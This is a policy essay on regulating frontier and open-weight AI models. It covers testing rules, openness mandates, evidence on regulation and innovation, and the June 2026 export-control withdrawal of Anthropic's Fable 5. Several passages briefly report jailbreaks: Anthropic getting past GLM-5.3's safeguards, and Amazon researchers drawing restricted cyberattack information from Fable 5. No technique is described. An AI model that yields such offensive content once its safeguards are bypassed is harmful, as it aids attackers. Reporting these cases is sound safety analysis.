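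*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories. Most would make money from cheap models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers, Together AI and Fireworks host the models, and DoorDash uses AI in its business. Mozilla, Vercel and Lambert's Interconnects, which all publish analysis of open models, also signed. According to the think tank CEPA, nearly 200 startups told the administration in a separate letter that they depended on Chinese models because they could not afford frontier prices. Immediate profit is harder to see as a motive for OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models. But both also publish smaller models, and neither would gain from a precedent for restricting them.

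Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign. In an Anthropic statement, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead supports keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

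Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Testing each model before release should settle such questions.

All three measures would also help Anthropic. Fewer chips would slow its Chinese rivals, and less distillation would protect its sales. Mandatory testing is the least self-serving, because it would bind Anthropic's own releases. But the company already runs extensive tests and could absorb the cost more easily than a small publisher of free models. Its denial also doesn't rule out lobbying for restrictions short of a ban, which the New York Times reported that Anthropic did.

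### Exemptions in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Article 53 excuses developers from both duties if they publish the weights and details of the architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

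The exemption ends at the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", so most frontier models fall outside it. It also requires a free and open-source licence, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that make some businesses obtain separate commercial terms. The licences for K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require this of large hosts, so neither model would be likely to qualify even if it were below the threshold.

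The argument for such an exemption is that users can examine a published model themselves and that its developer may earn nothing from it. The argument is stronger for architecture than for data, because people cannot read a model's training data from its weights, and none of the open releases that Mozilla checked described the data fully.

The American exemption for open-weight models has no upper limit. On 4 August 2026 White House officials told leading developers that the voluntary tests created by the June executive order would not cover these models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios reports that nothing in the unpublished framework restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for K3. An unnamed source familiar with the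 discussions said the framework relies on companies that want to be on good terms with the US government.

That is a fair reason to expect little cooperation from Moonshot, but a poor one for exempting American developers such as Meta, who do want Washington's goodwill. Officials can ask a closed developer to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but they exempted models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also warned that the exemption could help Chinese developers. By mid-October the government had taken no new Entity List action against those developers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

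### Testing and waiting before publication

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and allowing only those that pass onto the US market. A second Just Security article recommends that NIST write common standards for open and closed models, but notes that the agency cannot make them binding.

Models whose weights will be public have to be tested more rigorously than models offered only through hosted access. Testers should remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, since some users will. They should then compare it with the best model already available for download to measure how much publication would add to what people can already do.

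Such a test need not hurt the developer much. Moonshot waited 11 days after launching K3 to publish its weights, so a 30-day test starting at launch would have delayed publication by only 19 more days, and Moonshot would have been the only seller in the meantime. But a developer that sells no access would lose users' attention during the delay, and a model can lose its lead within months.

The main objection to a national test is that it would restrict the wrong companies. If the US tested only American models, developers who wanted free weights could turn to untested Chinese ones. If it also barred Chinese models that failed, law-abiding businesses would lose access to them while attackers downloaded them from elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective.

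Some developers already delay publishing weights voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then published it under the permissive MIT licence.

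The delay did little to improve the model's safeguards. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, and Anthropic got past the safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Better safeguards would not have lasted long anyway, so defenders gain from a delay mainly if they use it to repair their own software. Two weeks is very little time to do that.

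A regulator could instead base the delay on how far a model lags behind closed ones. For example, a rule could bar developers from publishing a model's weights until six months after the first closed model with similar hacking skills went on sale. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, so Z.ai would have had to wait two more months. Developers six months or more behind the frontier would not have to wait. The longest wait would apply to a company that wanted to publish the world's best model, whose release would also add the most risk.

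### Access without publication, and a trade with the labs

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues suggested ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights of highly capable models. They proposed staged release, controlled access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI. With controlled access, a company can still stop misuse and correct mistakes, but it can also cut off a critic or change a model that a customer is using, and nobody outside the company can keep a copy. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would leave AI companies less choice by requiring them to give certain software developers access to models that can find and fix flaws.

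*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that leading developers want. The safe harbour would protect them from antitrust penalties when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. Developers that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The paper argues that programmers turn to Chinese models partly because they cannot plan around one-off American releases.

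The older the published models were, the less the developer would lose. At the rate Mozilla measured, the price of a given level of capability falls to about a third of its starting point in a year, so a year-old model has lost most of its earning power. Customers could still choose it over the developer's newer models, and rivals with the weights could distil it without any limit on volume.

The evaluations give developers that would rather not publish a reason to want their models to fail. The safe harbour would work better if developers whose models failed had to publish an older or smaller model instead. Even then, companies could decline the safe harbour, and those with the most valuable models would have the most reason to do so.

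### Public support for open models

Governments can also pay for open models. Public funding suits models that are useful but hard to charge for, and it means regulators do not have to force anyone to publish weights. But funding frontier models would be expensive, and a publicly funded model is as hard to recall as any other open model.

Congress is considering a much cheaper measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to find out what holds back American open models and to help startups work with the government. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for security, censorship and misuse, and publish comparisons of their cost and performance with American ones. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*,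 2026). Evans, its sponsor, describes no new funding for training, so the bill would mainly give buyers better information.

### When required openness raises fees

A government might go further and require openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rival developer and a later period in which a customer can switch, both of which were absent from Qiu and colleagues' game. Its November 2026 version shows how an openness mandate can leave society worse off.

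Three companies take part. The incumbent is the only developer with a model in the first period, and it chooses how open to make that model and whether to charge a high or a low fee. The deployer adapts the model into an application for the public. The entrant is a rival developer that offers its own model in the second period at the low fee.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes leaving cheaper, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations with the entrant's model. Experience has the opposite effect. The more people use the application in the first period, the better the deployer knows the incumbent's model and the less it costs to keep adapting it. In the first period, the deployer's effort is

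E = (1 + η)(R − w) ÷ 2c

where η is the incumbent's openness, R is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, w is the fee and c scales the cost of adaptation. Effort also equals the amount of use. In the second period both developers are fully open and charge the low fee, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

kE ≥ η

where k is the strength of learning from experience. This leaves the incumbent with three sensible strategies:

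- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that heavy use builds enough experience to keep the deployer despite greater openness.

As k rises, the incumbent can move from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate. The table applies the paper's equations to one of its sets of illustrative values, with R at 5, c at 1, fees of 0.5 and 2.5, and openness of at most 1.5. Welfare is the three companies' combined profit plus the benefit to users.

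| k | Strategy with no rule | First-period fee | Openness | Welfare with no rule | Welfare if full openness is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.22 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.38 | 59 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

The last row shows what Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. Full openness makes the entrant so attractive that the incumbent stops trying to keep the deployer and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, although the model is slightly more open. Second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1, not enough to make up for the loss.

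With these values, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the very top of the range the model covers, and it never lowers welfare by more than about 9%. The mandate can more than double welfare when the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend. The paper therefore gives a regulator a reason to watch fees after imposing a mandate, but much less reason to expect the mandate to do harm.

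The trap can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to the entrant's model, because the incumbent then struggles to keep the deployer even by charging a low fee. It can also disappear if the published material gives little help in adopting a rival's model. Disclosure only to a regulator need not help rivals, though Xu and colleagues do not show that it would be better overall.

A subsidy can backfire through the same change in strategy. Suppose the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use and k is 0.185. The extra use makes the high fee more profitable, so the incumbent moves from Dominate to Defend and raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 even after the subsidy, and openness and first-period effort both fall by about 40%. In the paper's example, this happens only for k between about 0.180 and 0.187. For k between about 0.050 and 0.066,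 the subsidy instead moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the deployer and users all gain before counting the cost to taxpayers. The EU and Japan mostly subsidise computing facilities, not each use of a model, so the result does not apply directly to their programmes.

The economic model has one deployer, two periods and two possible fees. Xu and colleagues assume the developers' AI models are equally capable, nobody invests in better ones and the deployer considers only its current profit when choosing its effort. In the basic version, the entrant always arrives. When they let the entrant stay out because of the cost of entry, a mandate could raise welfare by bringing it in. They leave out safety and the cost of compliance.

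The most important assumption for a rule requiring developers to publish weights is that the incumbent still sets the price of access after fully opening its model. It could do that if it published only documentation and tools, or if its licence required other hosts to pay, as Moonshot's does. Under a licence as permissive as GLM-5.3's, any company with enough servers could undercut the higher fee, so the incumbent would have little power to charge it.

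## Measuring whether regulation hinders innovation and growth

Economic models can show how a rule might backfire, but measuring whether rules have slowed companies down in practice requires data. The rules for frontier models are too new for good studies, so the best evidence comes from privacy law, French labour law and the approval of medical devices. Some of this evidence applies to AI developers much better than the rest.

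### Setting up a fair test

A law can reduce the number of new companies without changing total investment, or cut the number of products while raising their average quality. A researcher therefore has to choose an outcome before looking for an effect. For frontier AI, the outcome could be money invested, companies founded, models released or the quality of those models.

The researcher must then estimate what would have happened without the law. Economists often do this with a method called difference-in-differences:

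effect = (change where the law applies) − (change where it does not)

Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in Europe and 100 in the US. Europe passes a law, after which European deals fall to 90 and American deals rise to 120. The estimated effect of the law is (−10) − (+20), or 30 fewer deals a month. This assumes that without the law, European deals would have grown as much as American deals.

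The method exaggerates the loss when investment moves from one region to the other. Suppose both regions would have reached 110 deals without the law, but ten European deals moved to the US and another ten never happened. Europe would then have 90 deals and the US 120, so the formula would give a loss of 30, although the world lost only ten. The figure of 30 might interest a European finance minister, but it is the wrong one for judging whether regulation reduces innovation overall.

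The time span of a study also affects its results. A study that ends a year after a law takes effect covers the confusion of adjusting to it but misses any later recovery. A longer study includes other events, such as a recession or a pandemic, that could also explain the result.

A reliable estimate of the total effect does not show how the rule caused it. In the payback formula, direct compliance cost raises F, the fixed cost of research and training, while delay shortens W, the sales window. Uncertainty about what a rule will require can do harm before either changes, because investors may not fund the model at all. A regulator needs to know which of these is the problem, because simpler paperwork does not help a company that is waiting for an answer.

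### Why good rules might cost little

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter suggested that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more innovative, and he developed the idea with Claes van der Linde in 1995. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds that companies respond to such rules by inventing things, such as a cleaner way to make the same product. The strong form holds that these inventions often earn or save companies more than the rule costs them, so the rule makes them more profitable. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?* gives one possible reason, which is that heavy regulation can force companies to replace established technologies.

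The weak form already has an example in AI. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after the US government objected to a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in June 2026, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared framework for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Support for the strong form would require evidence that this work made Anthropic more money than it cost.

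Critics of the strong form ask why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. Supporters reply that managers overlook opportunities, and that a company may avoid an expensive improvement if its competitors can copy it. The first reply is more convincing for a factory that wastes energy than for AI developers competing hard to improve their models. The second fits safety research fairly well, because developers can use much of what their competitors learn. But engineers who build safeguards could have built something else, so counting new safety tools as innovation overstates the gain unless one subtracts the work they displaced.

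Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, makes a broader case against the idea that governments must choose between regulating technology and encouraging it. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies make up 73%. Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

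- Europe's digital market is still fragmented, which makes it hard for a company to expand across the continent.
- Its capital markets are too small to fund that expansion.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure and so discourage risk.
- Its immigration policies do too little to attract foreign talent.

The US has the corresponding strengths, and Bradford thinks it could regulate more strictly without losing its lead.

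The view that regulation hinders innovation has powerful supporters. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the EU it was "late to the race" in AI because of its rules. Many of the companies that agree have money at stake. Apple, Google and Meta warned that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their competitors, could harm innovation, and Amazon commissioned a study with a similar warning.

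Amazon, Google and Facebook all started before 2005, so the strict digital laws that the EU passed from 2016 onwards cannot explain why they are American. This partly supports Bradford's argument, but regulation could do some harm even if the four other causes explain most of the gap. The causes may also overlap, since strict rules that drive away American investors would make it harder for European companies to raise money. China further complicates the comparison because, as Bradford acknowledges, it regulated its technology companies lightly until recently and they thrived. Three large economies are too few to separate the effects of so many causes.

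Regulation might also increase demand. A bank or hospital cannot easily check a model's safety itself and may refuse to buy one until somebody it trusts has done so. A credible test could therefore raise Q, the amount sold. On the earlier illustrative estimate, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic $0.9 billion in revenue. A 1.3% rise in a year's sales at its third-quarter pace would replace that.

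Developers could already pay an outside auditor for such assurance if customers valued it, but customers may not be able to tell a strict audit from a lenient one, and one company's accident can damage trust in the whole industry. A common legal standard helps with both problems. Some safety measures also put customers off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers".

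### European privacy law and venture capital

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in European start-ups with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to the US, and by more for young companies and those that relied on data, according to a summary by the journal's publisher (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later separated American investors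 from European ones, using data to the end of 2019.

| European deals | Study | Estimated fall in monthly number |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | 2021 | 26.1% |
| Start-ups that rely heavily on data | 2021 | About 31% |
| Early-stage deals | 2021 | 34% |
| Start-ups up to three years old | 2021 | 30.3% |
| Deals led by American investors | 2025 | 20.6% |
| Deals by European investors | 2025 | 13.0%, not statistically significant |

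Some of the missing investment may have moved to the US, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The 2021 study found a similar drop relative to the rest of the world, so the result does not depend only on the comparison with the US, though money could have moved to other countries too. The effect was largest in the first six months. In the later study, the fall in deals by European investors could be due to chance, which weakens the case for a general collapse.

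The difference between how American and European investors responded to GDPR fits a shortage of reliable information better than a simple rise in costs. A start-up's compliance bill is the same wherever its investors live, but an American investor may find it harder to judge whether the start-up is breaking European law. The probability of a joint deal between American and European investors rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans took part without leading. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) find that established American investors led fewer group deals and made fewer investments alone.

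Start-ups had good reason to be uncertain, because nobody knew which ways of obtaining consent the courts would accept, and many of the large platforms they relied on announced their own plans only when enforcement began. Jia and Wagman disclose financial support from Data Catalyst for the 2025 study.

The percentages do not transfer to frontier developers. GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, whereas the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Frontier developers also raise money from investors who can afford expert legal advice on a single deal. However, the retreat of distant investors matters to any country that hopes to attract foreign money for its AI developers, because foreign investors may leave while local ones stay if the country cannot explain its rules clearly.

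### European privacy law and phone apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove about a third of available apps off the store and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32% and total usage by 30.6%.

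Those losses are so large because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. A law that raises costs therefore prevents some apps that would have become popular, along with those that few people would have wanted. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps.

The comparison group is a serious weakness. GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, almost two months before enforcement began. Apple's store, which also had to follow GDPR, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, and it had already been shrinking.

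This criticism makes the estimate of departures unreliable. It affects the estimate of new arrivals less, because removing old apps does not stop anyone from launching new ones, though Google's changes to how it reviewed and ranked apps may have discouraged some launches. In a separate survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. GDPR therefore probably did reduce the number of apps, but the evidence is not strong enough to conclude that it halved the number of new ones.

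The study is also relevant to whether regulation creates trust. Apps became less intrusive after GDPR, partly continuing an earlier trend, and new apps were used more on average. Janßen and colleagues attribute the higher average use to higher costs, which only more popular apps could cover, but greater trust could also explain it. Kollnig and Binns note that app downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, but app use was already growing quickly, so the increase does not show that the law made people more willing to download apps.

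Developers added about 200,000 apps to the Play Store each quarter before GDPR, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. A rule that applies only to those companies cannot prevent thousands of cheap experiments unless it also raises costs for the businesses that build on their models. A government could do far more damage by requiring the maker of each small application to repeat safety work the model's developer has already done.

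### Size thresholds in France

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and meet several other obligations. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used that threshold to study how regulation affects patents. It found unusually few innovative companies just below the threshold. When demand rose in companies' export markets, most innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to become subject to the rules.

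Aghion and colleagues estimated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would cut annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The drop near the threshold appears directly in the data, but the national figure depends on their model of how companies grow.

The loss was confined to incremental patents. A company that expects crossing the threshold to raise its costs has little reason to cross it for a small improvement, but may still do so for a major invention. The rules also shifted innovation towards labour-saving machines. That is consistent with the weak Porter hypothesis, although the new inventions did not make up for the lost ones. Aghion and colleagues cite other studies of labour law that reached different conclusions, including that stronger job protection increased innovation or that it mainly reduced radical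 innovation.

SB 53 also has a threshold, set at $500 million in annual revenue, but a successful frontier developer is unlikely to stay small to avoid it. If its revenue grew tenfold a year, it would go from $250 million to $500 million in less than four months. A company is more likely to change how it trains a model to stay below a limit on computation. If the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations discouraged developers, an unusual number of models would fall just below it, which researchers could check.

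The finding about small improvements may apply better to frontier AI. Having to write a report for each new model under SB 53 matters little for a major advance, but it could lead a company to combine several minor updates into one.

### Waiting for approval of medical devices

Medical devices offer the closest comparison with pre-release testing of AI models, because companies often need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before selling them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to introduce a new type of high-risk device spent 34% longer in the approval process than companies that followed with similar products. The extra 7.2 months accounted for more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Consistent with this added cost, small companies were less likely to be the first to introduce a new type of device.

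Stern found that approval time for medical devices had little to do with how technically novel a device was, but fell once the regulator published objective guidelines. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* puts the reduction at about 40%, or 6.1 months, for nine types of device. Because the approval requirement stayed in place throughout, this is better evidence about the effect of uncertainty than a comparison between a regulated industry and an unregulated one would be. Regulators may have chosen to write guidelines for devices they already understood well, which would explain part of the improvement.

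A similar delay would be far more damaging in AI. A device can sell for years, but Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so a developer that waited 7.2 months might find a free equivalent already available. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes the same problem with patents, which keep running while a company waits for approval. It cites a model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%.

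Approval rules for medical devices can also remain in place after they stop being useful. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines cases in which American regulators relaxed the rules for some established types of device but not others. After the rules were relaxed, companies developed more and better technologies, new companies entered the market and the prices of medical procedures fell. Serious adverse events, including severe injuries, did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability.

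Rogers' results support reviewing a testing requirement once regulators know the product well, and dropping it if other protections work. They are weak evidence against testing new frontier models. Regulators had years of experience with the devices whose rules they relaxed, and patients could sue the manufacturer. A frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

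### Compliance costs and training costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that checks could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimates cover products such as software for screening job applicants, but not the duties that the Act later placed on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

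SB 53 mainly requires staff time, so salaries can give a rough idea of its cost. If a frontier developer hired 30 people solely to comply, at $500,000 each, it would spend $15 million a year. That is about 3% of the estimated $490 million cost of one 2025 training run, and less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual research spending at its pace in early 2026. A start-up with a $3 million budget would spend 10% of it on one compliance officer costing $300,000. But SB 53 does not apply to most such companies, because they never train a model with anything close to 10^26 operations.

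For a frontier developer, delay can cost more than paperwork. The illustrative loss of $0.9 billion over 30 days is $30 million a day, so a half-day wait would cost as much as the whole compliance team for a year. The developer would therefore gain more from faster answers from the regulator than from shorter reports. For a small company with little revenue to lose, the reports could be the larger burden.

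### Investment and releases since the new laws

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Investment in the companies they cover has been very large since then. A funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and the company was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading in November. Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion on capital investments that year. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Fable 5 in June, Sonnet 5 around the start of July and Fable 5.2 in November.

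These figures show that the two laws did not halt frontier development. But investment was rising so fast for other reasons that the laws could have caused a modest slowdown without it showing in the figures. There is also no obvious comparison group among leading American developers, because the same laws cover nearly all of them.

California has much less power over Chinese developers, so they offer an alternative comparison, though an imperfect one. If SB 53 had slowed American companies substantially, Chinese open-weight models should have gained ground soon after it took effect. Instead, Epoch AI's estimate of their lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026, a change too small to be strong evidence for or against a slowdown. Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap in July, but its developer had also improved its training methods.

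Launch dates would be a better test of the EU's AI Act. If developers regularly released the same model later in Europe than in the US, the delay would measure part of what European customers lose. A researcher would still have to check whether the Act caused the delay, since privacy and competition laws apply to the same products.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The clearest recent case of government action stopping sales of a frontier model came from an export control order, not from either law. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the US or abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, but its other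 models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

*Anthropic, Trump, and Fable 5* (2026), an essay from the market research firm IDC, describes an order to Anthropic as the first time the US government had restricted a publicly available commercial AI model on national security grounds. It says the company had "mere hours" to comply. By comparison, GDPR gave companies two years to prepare.

The government's case began with a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had got the model to produce restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, so it had a financial reason to keep them on sale. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account, which Saunders relates in *AIPolitics 21*. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, its chief executive refused, and they then reluctantly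 used export controls. If an attacker could have exploited the flaw at once, weeks of notice would have defeated the purpose of the controls.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It said that it had spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but the difficulty is real, because no developer could know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

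The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for some users on 26 June and on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's total sales over 18 days would have been about $1.6 billion at its average pace for the first half of 2026, or $3.3 billion at its faster third-quarter pace. The withdrawal probably lost it only a small fraction of that, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order and customers could still use older models. The withdrawal fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

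Investors do not seem to have lost confidence for long. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier in June, and Kahn warned that the order might make its shares less attractive. Five months later, investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares. The sale does not rule out harm from the order, because the company had grown a great deal in the meantime.

The effect on customers may last longer. Kahn reported in July that businesses, especially in Europe, had begun to doubt whether they should depend on American frontier models for anything essential, and that many more American companies were discussing open models. The rise in open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fits Kahn's account, but the release of better open models could also have contributed, alongside the order. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within a day of the shutdown, and Moonshot launched K3 in July.

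The episode is therefore poor evidence about regulation in general. The order applied to one developer while its rivals kept selling, and it came without a published standard or a fixed date for a decision. It also contrasted with the order on voluntary testing that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. Dean Ball could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. SB 53 differs on nearly all these points, since it applies to every large frontier developer, sets out their duties in advance and does not make them wait for permission.

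The withdrawal is a test of how much harm a government does when it suddenly uses broad discretion. A government may sometimes need to stop access to a model immediately, but it can still publish the conditions for doing so and the steps that would restore access. In early July there were reports that officials were working with leading developers on explicit cybersecurity standards. The White House had not published its framework by mid-October, so customers deciding whether they needed a fallback could not know what might cause the next withdrawal.

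## Setting limits that bind all competitors

The export control order of June 2026 stopped one developer while its rivals kept selling. A developer that voluntarily delays a model is in much the same position. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signatories wanted the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

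### Why each company releases early

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs six more weeks of safety work. Each can wait or release now. Apart from the $2.5 billion, the figures are invented:

- If both models go on sale at the same time, now or in six weeks, each earns $5 billion over its life.
- If only one company waits, it loses $2.5 billion of that to the other. This is about what Anthropic earned in six weeks of early 2026 after serving and selling costs, so it is a high estimate of what a delay could cost.
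- Each early release costs both companies an average of $1 billion, because an accident with either model would frighten away customers of both.

The table shows what each company earns, in billions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 5.0, B 5.0 | A 1.5, B 6.5 |
| **A releases now** | A 6.5, B 1.5 | A 3.0, B 3.0 |

A earns $1.5 billion more by releasing now than by waiting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release now and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, which makes the early releases worse for society than for the companies.

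A would wait alone if it expected its own early release to cost it more than $2.5 billion. Stricter liability could have that effect.

Companies also release models repeatedly, which gives them a way to cooperate without a law. B could wait this time and threaten never to wait again if A releases early. Releasing early would earn A an extra $1.5 billion once and cost it $2 billion in every later round. Waiting is A's better plan if it values a dollar of profit in the next round at 43 cents or more in this one, which most companies would. But B has to be able to see what A is doing, and outsiders may not notice a model that A only uses internally. The threat also fails if A expects one early model to speed up its research so much that B never catches up.

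### A common rule and a company outside it

Now suppose the government fines any company $2 billion for releasing early. If B waits, A earns $4.5 billion by releasing and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases, A earns $1 billion by releasing and $1.5 billion by waiting. Waiting is now A's better choice either way, so both companies wait. Neither pays the fine, and each earns $2 billion more than it would have without the rule.

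The fine has to be larger than $1.5 billion divided by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $3 billion. The $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be far too small to change either company's choice.

A third company, C, can undo this. Suppose C has an equally good model, is based where the rule does not apply and releases immediately. If A and B obey the rule, each loses $2.5 billion of business to C and $1 billion to the risk of an accident with C's model, which leaves $1.5 billion. If A breaks the rule while B waits, A keeps its own customers and shares B's lost business with C. After a $2 billion fine, A earns $2.25 billion, which is more than it would earn by obeying, so the fine no longer deters it.

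A higher fine would make A and B wait, but they would then have good reason to lobby against the rule. If there were no rule and all three companies released early, each would earn $2 billion, which is more than A and B would earn by obeying.

A and B would still be better off with the rule if C's model were weak enough that it took less than $2 billion of business from each of them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only four months behind in early 2026. If the outsider kept going at full speed, one six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, and three would use up all of it.

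### Amodei's speed limit

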